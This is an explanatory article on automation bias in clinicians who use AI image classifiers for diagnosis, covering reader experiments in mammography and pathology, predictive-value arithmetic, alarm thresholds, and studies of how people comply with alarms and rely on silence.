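# Automation bias in people who use AI image classifiers for high-stakes diagnosis

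## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour the output of an automated system over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Psychologists first described it in pilots. It has become a concern in medicine because clinicians now read many X-rays, scans and tissue slides with the help of image classifiers. This software assigns an image, or a region of it, to a class such as "cancer" or "normal", usually based on a score. It can help a good deal. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*. But every classifier is sometimes wrong, and the user then has to notice the error.

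A reader (a clinician who judges mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast) opens a case in the NHS Breast Screening Programme. The software outlines every region that it scores at 10 or more on a scale of suspicion from 0 to 100. A cancer is visible on the image, but the software has not outlined it. The reader's eyes rest on the image slightly less often than they would without the software, and the reader passes the case as normal. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Automation bias in action*, using 14 cancers that a commercial product had missed. Ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged the cases without the software and again six weeks later with it. The median share of those cancers that they caught fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

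### What the reader sees, and when

The simplest output is a label, such as "cancer" or a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to grade breast findings. The label is usually based on a score, which some products display. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram from the Taib experiment on which the software outlined three regions and scored two of them at 35 and one at 10. An outline or a box adds a location, so the reader can inspect the spot directly. A heat map colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Imaging Technology News (2023) pictured one interface in which the reader can turn the heat map off.

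The threshold is the score above which the classifier raises an alarm. In the Taib experiment it was 10, so a region that scored 9 looked the same to the reader as one that scored 0. The absence of an alarm can therefore mean that the classifier found nothing or that a region scored just below the threshold.

Hospitals can use the classifier at different stages of diagnosis. In triage, it sorts cases before anyone reads them. One stroke system alerts the team when it flags a blocked large vessel on a CT scan. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, it brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. Triage can also remove the safest-looking cases, which makes disease more common among the rest. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of a screening population would only raise the share of women with cancer from about 0.4%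 to 0.8%.

Other systems display their output while the clinician is looking, such as software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Older mammography software instead gave a second opinion, which the reader called up after first examining the images alone. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a procedure in which a reader who had already decided to recall a woman for further tests was not supposed to drop the recall after seeing the prompts. Of these arrangements, only the second opinion allows a record of what the reader thought beforehand, which is needed to measure the bias.

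### From cockpits to clinics

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept in the 1990s, in research with NASA on automated cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. They divided the errors in two. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system was silent, as in the mammogram above. An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of a box around harmless tissue. (Later researchers named the underlying tendencies: compliance is acting as if a target is present when the alarm sounds, and reliance is acting as if none is present when the system is silent.)

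When explaining their decisions, the pilots in that study also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared. This is a good reason to rely more on people's decisions than on their own accounts when measuring the bias.

In *Automation*, Skitka ran a cleaner test with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

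Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Yet over all 100 events, the aided group gave more correct responses than the unaided group (88.7 against 83.7). An aid can thus raise average accuracy while making particular errors far more common, so average accuracy is a poor test for automation bias.

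The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. So people can rely too much on a system even when they underestimate it.

Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, but not with people advised by a human. Her comparison therefore does not establish her conclusion that the bias is unique to automated settings. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. Automation bias may be largely people's ordinary tendency to follow advice.

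Automation complacency differs from automation bias in that the user checks the system, or the raw evidence, too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. A radiologist who skips a corner of the image because the software left it unmarked shows complacency. A radiologist who looks at a lesion, finds it suspicious and then dismisses it because the software left it unmarked shows automation bias, having checked the evidence but given the output too much weight. Both radiologists make an error of omission and their final reports look the same, so Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model to cover complacency and bias.

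Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" because it implies that the operator is at fault. In their mammography research, software made some readers worse on some cases even though users reported mistrusting it. They also describe how a tool that raises many false alarms can lead to missed cancers without any deference to it, because the false alarms use up the reader's time and the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly.

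Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, whatever its source. Researchers usually study it with numbers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first alone and then, after two weeks, with an AI estimate on display. A standard measure for such data is the weight of advice:

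weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first answers 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the expert adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are identical, because it divides by the difference between them. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate shaped the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, which they interpreted as moderate anchoring. But they also cite the view that a weight of one half is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent. A weight near one half shows that the AI influenced the expert, but whether that influence did harm depends on whether the AI estimate was right.

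Researchers do not use the terms "automation bias" and "anchoring" consistently. In a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers used "automation bias" when radiologists saw a wrong output before deciding, and "anchoring" when they saw it afterwards and abandoned a correct first reading. Rosbach and colleagues use "automation bias" for abandoning a correct judgement. Comparing published rates therefore requires checking what each team counted.

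### Counting the classifier's errors

A classifier that gives one of two answers can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 scans.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 correct alarms | 180 false alarms | 270 |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 720 correct silences | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The standard measures all come from these counts:

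- Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged: 720 of 900, or 80%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are right: 90 of 270, or 33%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "normal" outputs that are right: 720 of 730, or 98.6%.

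The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV, here 67%, and the false omission rate is 1 − NPV, here 1.4%. Machine-learning researchers call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall", which is confusing in breast screening, where "recall" means calling a patient back for further tests.

A classifier's error profile is how its errors divide between false alarms and misses. In the example, there are 18 false alarms for every miss. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms and add some misses. PPV falls as the disease becomes rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

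At the table's rate of ten misses in 1,000 scans, a researcher would have to show each reader 1,000 scans to observe ten responses to a miss. Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions, therefore tend to use an enriched case set, with far more disease or far more classifier errors than clinicians see in practice. Of the 60 cases in the Taib experiment, 40 were cancers, and the software had missed 14 of them. It had also raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

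### Harmful and helpful switches

To measure the bias on a given case, a researcher needs to know what the reader decides alone, what the classifier puts out and what the reader decides after seeing it. Each of these is right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, list all eight and compare how different schools of research score them. In plainer terms they are:

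| Reader alone | Classifier | Reader afterwards | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Reader withstood a wrong output |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Reader passed over a correct output |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Agreement, with no sign of influence |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, with no sign of influence |
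| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Reader improved despite the output |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Reader slipped despite the output |

A harmful switch is the closest thing to a direct observation of automation bias. Any account of harmful switches should also report helpful ones, because both result from the same willingness to follow the AI's output. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI estimates improved the experts' overall performance but also led to some harmful switches.

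Pathologists made harmful switches at a rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Any such rate depends on its denominator. Dividing by every pair of judgements gives a lower figure because it includes pairs in which the reader was wrong from the start or the AI was right, so no harmful switch could happen. The Milan team divided only by the cases in which they had deliberately falsified the AI's output, and got about a third. Different denominators can produce a gap on their own, so the difference between the two rates is little evidence that pathologists are more resistant than radiologists.

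Agreement with a wrong output is not by itself evidence of bias, because the reader might have made the same error alone. A faint cancer, for example, is hard for both software and people to detect. In the Taib experiment, of the cancers that the software missed, the median reader missed 29% when working without the software and 61% when working with it. The estimate of the software's effect is the difference, about 32 percentage points. Yet 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a scoring method that counts every shared error as overreliance on the AI. Counting how often people change their answers does not solve this problem either, unless the count separates changes for the better from changes for the worse.

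People sometimes give different answers when they look at a difficult image twice, so a single harmful switch does not prove that the AI's output caused it. A second unaided reading would show how often answers change without AI, but the Taib, Rosbach and Milan experiments each included only one unaided reading.

All three used a paired design, which compares each reader's answers with and without the software. Pairing suits medical research because specialists are scarce and differ widely in skill, and it is the only way to identify individual switches. However, one session can affect the next, so researchers leave a gap for readers to forget the cases: two weeks for the pathologists, at least a month in Milan, and six weeks in the Taib experiment. The order of the sessions is harder to deal with. The unaided reading came first in each experiment, so any effect of practice is mixed with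 the effect of the software. This may matter for an odd result in the Taib experiment, where readers' specificity on the healthy cases with false alarms rose from 21% to 39% once they had the software. Weak marks may have reassured them, or they may have improved with practice. Having half of the readers start with the software would help to separate its effect from that of practice.

A paired design can also fit into a single sitting, with the reader committing to an answer, seeing the output and then having the chance to revise. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of procedure, and 20 tested laypeople. The reader has no time to forget the case between the two answers. But the procedure measures people who have already committed to an answer, whereas a radiologist who sees the marks as soon as the image opens never commits to one beforehand.

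Comparing separate groups, as Skitka did, avoids memory and order effects because each student sees the events only once, with or without the aid. However, this design cannot show which aided students would have caught a given event alone, so it gives a difference between two error rates rather than a count of switches. Chance differences between the groups also add noise, so detecting small effects takes many more participants. In Skitka's study, aided students missed 2.44 events on average and unaided students missed 0.18, a difference large enough that 40 students per group were more than sufficient.

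Large clinical trials also compare groups, but the groups are made up of patients. MASAI randomised women to AI-supported or standard reading, so it provides strong evidence about the yield of a screening programme. But each woman's images went through only one of the two procedures, so when AI-supported readers missed a cancer, we cannot tell from the trial's totals whether it would have been caught without the software.

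## Why most alarms from a sensitive classifier are false

In the invented example of 1,000 scans, a tenth of the patients had the disease and one alarm in three was correct. Fewer than 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer, and at that prevalence even a good classifier raises dozens of false alarms for each cancer it flags. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

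### From sensitivity to predictive value

Let D stand for disease and A for an alarm. Sensitivity is then P(A | D), the probability of an alarm given disease. A user looking at an alarm needs the reverse, P(D | A), which is the PPV. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(D | A) = P(A | D) × P(D) ÷ P(A)

P(D) is the prevalence. P(A), the share of all cases that set off an alarm, is the sum of the diseased cases that the classifier flags and the healthy cases that it flags by mistake. Substituting these gives

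PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same steps for a silent classifier give

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

The theorem is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

odds after an alarm = odds before × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

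The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio of an alarm. In the invented example it is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, the odds that a woman has it before any alarm are about 1 to 166. For half of the alarms to be right, the classifier's likelihood ratio must reach 166. With a sensitivity of 94%, that would require a specificity of 99.4%, well above what radiologists achieve. PPV is low in screening mostly because the disease is rare.

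### Why makers set the threshold low

Makers often set the alarm threshold low on purpose, which makes an even larger share of alarms false. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule for such decisions, which is to act as if disease is present when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Someone who considers a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm should want an alarm whenever the odds are above 1 to 200. Nearly all alarms close to that limit will be false, but under this rule they are still worth raising.

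A maker has another reason to favor sensitivity when a person checks the classifier's output. That person can dismiss a false alarm after a second look, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed until it has grown.

In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of Transpara, a commercial mammography product that at the time scored examinations up to 10. Raising the threshold from 3 to 9 reduced false alarms from 71.8% to 10.8% of all examinations but increased misses from 0.02% to 0.12%. Per 10,000 examinations, that is about 6,100 fewer false alarms and 10 more misses. The estimates are rough because the pooled studies used different versions of the software and some did not count cancers found after a clear screening result.

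### One product at two thresholds

Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran Transpara on 26,693 digital mammography exams. They compared its output with the original reports, which radiologists had written without AI. They used a state registry to identify cancers diagnosed within a year of each exam, according to ITN's *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025).

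The software sorted examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk. Only elevated risk counts as an alarm at the higher threshold, while intermediate risk also counts at the lower one. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* lists a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 58.6% at the lower threshold, and 74.4% and 86.3% at the higher. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 93.3%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 examinations, using a round figure of 60 women with cancer for illustration.

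| | Software, lower threshold | Software, higher threshold | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 56 | 45 | 53 |
| Cancers missed | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| False alarms | 4,115 | 1,362 | 666 |
| PPV | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| NPV | 99.94% | 99.82% | 99.93% |

The study's counts fit the table. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false alarms in the elevated category and 7,365 in the intermediate one, which together make up 41% of the examinations.

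Some of these alarms may have correctly flagged cancers that were confirmed only later. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 examinations from the British health service. The software flagged 25% of the cancers that readers found only at the next screening round, three years later. Most such alarms would count as false in a study with one year of follow-up.

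In the table, lowering the threshold catches about 12 more cancers and adds about 2,750 false alarms, or about 234 for each extra cancer. Whether the extra cancers justify the false alarms depends on how the reader responds to each alarm. If the reader glances at the marked spot and moves on, 234 glances are worth making to find another cancer. If the reader recalls every woman the software flags, about 42% of women return for more tests, compared with 7% under the radiologists. Chen and colleagues, whom Hall quotes, worried that automation bias would cause many unnecessary recalls even if radiologists were selective.

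The extra alarms are also weaker evidence of cancer than they appear to be. The intermediate category contained 19.6% of the cancers (94.0 minus 74.4) but 27.7% of the healthy examinations (86.3 minus 58.6). A woman in that category was therefore slightly less likely to have cancer than a woman picked at random from the whole group (about 0.4% against 0.6% in the worked example). A display that showed only "alarm" at the lower threshold would combine these women with the elevated-risk group, in which 3.2% have cancer. The intermediate category contained few cancers, so its exact cancer rate is uncertain.

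A newer version of the product did somewhat better at Johns Hopkins. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covered 24,427 screening examinations there. Among women with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy marker, 1.1% of intermediate results turned out to be cancer, a little above the 0.85% prevalence. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one raised the PPV from 2.2% to 13.6% but reduced the share of cancers detected from 92.1% to 49.4%.

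### The same software in a laboratory and a clinic

Suppose the software runs at the lower UCLA threshold, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on an enriched case set of 10,000 examinations, half of them from patients with cancer. It now flags 4,700 cancers, misses 300 and raises 2,070 false alarms. The PPV is 69% and the NPV is 91%.

A reader in this laboratory would learn that an alarm is usually right and that about one in 11 cases without an alarm is cancer. In the clinic, about one alarm in 74 would be right, and about one in 1,600 cases without an alarm would be cancer. The classifier gives seven false alarms for every miss in the laboratory and more than 1,000 in the clinic. Habits that suit one setting could therefore do harm in the other, although these figures don't show whether readers adjust.

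The same effect appeared with real images in a competition to detect early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can become cancer) in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet's lining. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 systems, each at the threshold where it caught 90% of the neoplasia. On the full test set, where about 12% of images showed neoplasia, 32% of the best system's alarms were correct. When the organisers resampled the images so that there was one image with neoplasia for every 100 normal images, that figure fell to 3.5%.

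A change in prevalence can also make the displayed score misleading. Suppose a developer calibrates the software on a set of images, half of which show cancer, so that nine in ten images scored 90% show cancer. A score of 90% then multiplies the odds of cancer by nine. In a clinic with 60 cancers per 10,000 women, the same image has only about a 5% chance of showing cancer, but the screen still shows 90% unless someone recalibrates the software. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that a change in prevalence could make both the scores and the developers' chosen thresholds unreliable.

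These calculations simplify by treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed. At Johns Hopkins, the software raised false alarms more often in women with earlier breast surgery or a biopsy marker, sometimes on the scar or the marker itself, although cancer was about as common in these women as in others. At the higher threshold, the PPV of the "elevated risk" label was about 5% in these women, compared with 13.6% in the rest.

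Specificity can also drift over time. Kelly and colleagues set their software's threshold using images from 2016, then ran the software silently at 12 London sites in 2023. It flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice the rate of the first human readers, and the team had to raise the threshold after about two weeks.

### Several classes, one accuracy figure

Many classifiers have more than two classes, and each class has its own sensitivity and PPV. The next table gives an invented example with 1,000 tissue slides. Rows show the true class and columns show the classifier's output.

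| | Output: benign | Output: precancer | Output: cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly benign | 720 | 78 | 2 | 800 |
| Truly precancer | 9 | 140 | 1 | 150 |
| Truly cancer | 5 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 734 | 238 | 28 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels 885 of the 1,000 slides correctly, an accuracy of 88.5%. But it labels 238 slides as precancer, although only 150 show precancer, and it misses half of the cancers. When it labels a slide as cancer, it is right 25 times out of 28.

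A pathologist who knew only the classifier's overall accuracy would not know which labels to doubt. Even a warning that it over-calls precancer could mislead them. Of the 98 wrong precancer labels, 78 are too severe, but 20 are too mild and miss a cancer. A pathologist who responded to the warning by downgrading doubtful precancers to benign would make those 20 errors worse.

When most images belong to one class, a classifier can be highly accurate and still miss many cases in the other. One team in the Barrett's competition reported 97.25% accuracy on its own validation images, even though its system missed about a third of the neoplasia. Only about 5% of the images showed neoplasia, so a program that labelled every image normal would have scored about 95%.

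The overall error rate at a single threshold can also hide differences within one class. In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, software at one threshold detected only 41.2% of cancers in BI-RADS category 4A, which radiologists consider mildly suspicious, but 88.7% of those in the more suspicious categories 4B and 4C.

### How an ideal user would weigh an output

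An ideal user would start with the odds of disease based on their own reading and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the classifier's output. At the lower UCLA threshold, the ratio is 0.94 ÷ 0.414, or 2.3, for an alarm and 0.06 ÷ 0.586, or 0.10, for silence. An alarm therefore roughly doubles the odds of cancer, while silence divides them by about ten. When a sensitive classifier raises many false alarms, users should revise their estimate much more after silence than after an alarm.

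Suppose a reader studies a mammogram, puts the chance of cancer at 1% and considers a miss 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. She should therefore recall the woman if the chance is above about 2%. Without an alarm, she would not recall the woman. An alarm raises her estimate to 2.2%, so she should recall the woman even though the alarm is almost 98% likely to be false.

If she recognises the marked spot as an old scar that has not changed for years, her estimate might start at 0.1%. The alarm then raises it only to 0.2%, so she should dismiss it. A low PPV is therefore no reason to ignore every alarm. The right response depends on how suspicious the image looked beforehand and on information the reader has but the classifier lacks. The software in the UCLA study could not use a woman's earlier mammograms, which Chen and colleagues suggest as one reason for its many false alarms.

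Simple multiplication works only if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the reader's. Both are looking at the same image, so they often are related. The general rule, which Agarwal and colleagues use as their benchmark, allows for this:

log odds after the output = log odds from own reading + log [P(output | disease, own reading) ÷ P(output | no disease, own reading)]

The likelihood ratio depends on what the reader has already concluded. It must reflect how often the classifier fails to flag cancers *that this reader would overlook*. A reader who treats the two judgements as independent counts the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this error "signal dependence neglect" and found it in the radiologists they tested.

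In a hypothetical example, a reader and a classifier each miss 20 of 100 cancers, and the classifier does not flag 60% of the healthy cases that the reader passes. If their errors are independent, the classifier misses only four of the reader's 20 missed cancers. The absence of a flag on a case the reader has passed then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.6, which cuts the odds of a missed cancer to a third of what they were. If the classifier instead misses 12 of those 20, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or 1, and the absence of a flag gives the reader no information. The maximum number of cancers the pair could catch also falls from 96 to 88. The classifier's sensitivity is 80% in both cases, so sensitivity alone is not enough to judge how useful the classifier will be to a particular reader.

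Breast screening offers a rough test of how far the errors of software and human readers overlap, because some cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, after readers have judged the images normal. Google's software flagged 91% of the cancers that readers had detected at screening, but only 25% of these interval cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* found a similar gap with another system, which gave its top score to 92.7% of screen-detected cancers and 40.0% of interval cancers.

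The gap overstates the overlap because some interval cancers were not visible to anyone on the earlier mammogram. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 148 women with interval cancers. The software had flagged 90% of the examinations where they judged that the original reader had made an error. However, the software could flag an examination without marking the cancer. It located between 35% and 68% of the cancers that were visible on the earlier images, depending on their category.

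At Johns Hopkins, where readers saw the software's output as they worked, it had marked 92% of the cancers they caught but only three of the 18 they missed. The comparison is partly circular, because the marks may have helped readers catch some of those cancers. Kelly and colleagues avoided that problem by using old readings made without AI. When they simulated replacing one of two human readers with the software, the new pair found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but missed 40 that the humans had found.

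## How people respond to alarms and to silence

Real users may not weigh alarms and silence as an ideal user would. The main theory of their behaviour comes from the engineering researcher Joachim Meyer, who in the early 2000s distinguished compliance, the response to alarms, from reliance, the response to silence.

Meyer argued that people's willingness to act on alarms (compliance) should depend on how often alarms are right (the PPV), and their willingness to trust silence (reliance) on how often silence is right (the NPV). The NPV has no bearing on how someone should respond to an alarm. If people behave this way, lowering a classifier's threshold makes them slower to act on its alarms but more willing to trust its silence. If false alarms also make people distrust silence, they lose much of the benefit of a classifier that rarely misses anything.

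### Measuring the two responses

A person's answer depends on the image as well as on the alarm, so researchers need a way to isolate the alarm's influence. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person distinguishes targets from non-targets from how readily that person says "target". The second quantity is the decision criterion, c:

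c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Both rates describe the person's answers, not the classifier's. The hit rate is the share of targets that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of target-free images on which the person reports a target. The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The lower c is, the more readily the person reports a target.

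Researchers calculate c for images without the classifier (the baseline), for images with an alarm and for images on which the classifier is silent. Then

compliance = c(baseline) − c(alarm)

reliance = c(silence) − c(baseline)

Here is an invented example:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After an alarm | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.51 |
| After silence | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

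This reader's compliance is 0.51 and their reliance is 0.58. Values of zero would mean that the reader ignored the classifier.

The theory also gives an ideal size for each shift. It depends on d′, which measures how well the person distinguishes targets without help. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), or 1.68 in the example. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the person's, then

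ideal compliance = (log odds of a target after an alarm − log odds before) ÷ d′

ideal reliance = (log odds of a target before − log odds after silence) ÷ d′

The positive predictive value (PPV) determines the odds of disease after an alarm, and the negative predictive value (NPV) determines them after silence. The PPV therefore appears only in the formula for ideal compliance, which is how far people should shift their decision threshold after an alarm. The NPV appears only in the formula for ideal reliance, the corresponding shift after silence. This expresses mathematically Meyer's argument that compliance and reliance are separate responses. People who are better at telling diseased from healthy cases on their own have a higher d′ and should shift less. For the mammography software at the lower UCLA threshold, ideal reliance is nearly three times ideal compliance.

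### Tests with gauges and drones

Many of the early tests measured attention instead of the criterion. Someone who relies on an alarm's silence can concentrate on other work instead of watching the gauges behind it, while complying with an alarm means looking at the gauges as soon as it sounds.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had participants navigate a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems with the help of an alarm. More misses by the alarm reduced only participants' reliance on its silence. More false alarms appeared to reduce both that reliance and their compliance with its alerts, though the measures were too coarse to establish this firmly.

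In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots on similar missions. Each pilot faced ten system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

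| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges (quiet periods) | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges (busy periods) | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected (busy periods) | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay is measured from the alarm, or from the failure itself in the group without an alarm. As Meyer's theory implies, pilots whose alarm missed failures watched the gauges more but still looked promptly when it sounded. Pilots whose alarm gave false alarms complied less, as expected, and took about as long to look as those without an alarm. After looking, they spent roughly another seven seconds checking before they responded.

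But false alarms also seemed to affect reliance. Pilots in the false-alarm group looked at the gauges twice as much as those with a perfect alarm, even though their alarm announced nearly every failure. During busy periods, pilots with either type of unreliable alarm did worse than pilots with no alarm. Each pilot encountered only a few errors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave after long experience with a system.

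Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave people many more errors to learn from. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge designed to be hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, and that range changed on every trial. These failures occurred 40 times in 80 trials. One group's aid announced all 40 but also raised 32 false alarms. Another group's aid missed 32 of the failures but raised no false alarms. A third group had a perfect aid, and a fourth had none.

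Misses did not reduce compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the aid that raised false alarms took 1.69 seconds.

Reliance was measured in the period before any alarm or failure. A user whose aid never misses a failure can ignore the gauge until the aid sounds. Yet students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target badly during this period, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and about 100 to 130 for those with a perfect aid or none. Chance could explain the gap between the two unreliable aids. False alarms thus reduced both reliance and the response to alarms, while misses reduced mainly reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone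 aid were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students without any aid.

Poor tracking alone cannot show whether a student distrusted the silence or was preparing for the next alarm. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, and a student who expects an alarm within seconds, and knows that it may well be false, has good reason to read a difficult gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this possibility but noted that the students then responded more slowly, when preparation should have made them faster.

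### Tests with images

Wiczorek and colleagues measured decisions instead of attention, in a task closer to reading a scan. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, with each grid shown for two seconds. Half the grids contained a 3. In the aided blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") came before each grid. After each answer, the students learned whether it was right and gained or lost ten points accordingly.

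Red cues were right 90% of the time in two groups. Green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other, but this difference had no detectable effect on compliance, which fits Meyer's argument.

The other two groups had green cues that were right 90% of the time, with a PPV of 0.75 in one group and 0.95 in the other. Both groups should have relied on green cues equally, but students relied on them when the PPV was 0.95 and not at all when it was 0.75. Given how well they did without cues, ideal reliance in the second group would have been roughly 1.6 to 2.2. In all four groups, students would have done better by following every cue.

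To lower the PPV while keeping the NPV and the number of targets fixed, the researchers had to make the aid less accurate overall. The students might have been responding to the lower overall accuracy. However, overall accuracy differed by just as much between the two groups with different NPVs, and their compliance was similar. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, reported the same asymmetry in response times, though not in subjective estimates.

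A later experiment suggests that 0.75 is not a general cut-off for reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to judge from pictures of bars whether products were intact or faulty. The PPV and NPV were both 0.9 for a strong aid and 0.7 for a weak one. Half the students received feedback after each answer in the main test. The ideal values below come from the formulas above.

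| | Compliance | Reliance | Ideal value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong aid, with feedback | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Strong aid, no feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weak aid, with feedback | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak aid, no feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Students with the weak aid relied on it to some extent, even though only 70% of its alarms were correct. Without feedback, students underused the strong aid, especially when it indicated that a product was intact.

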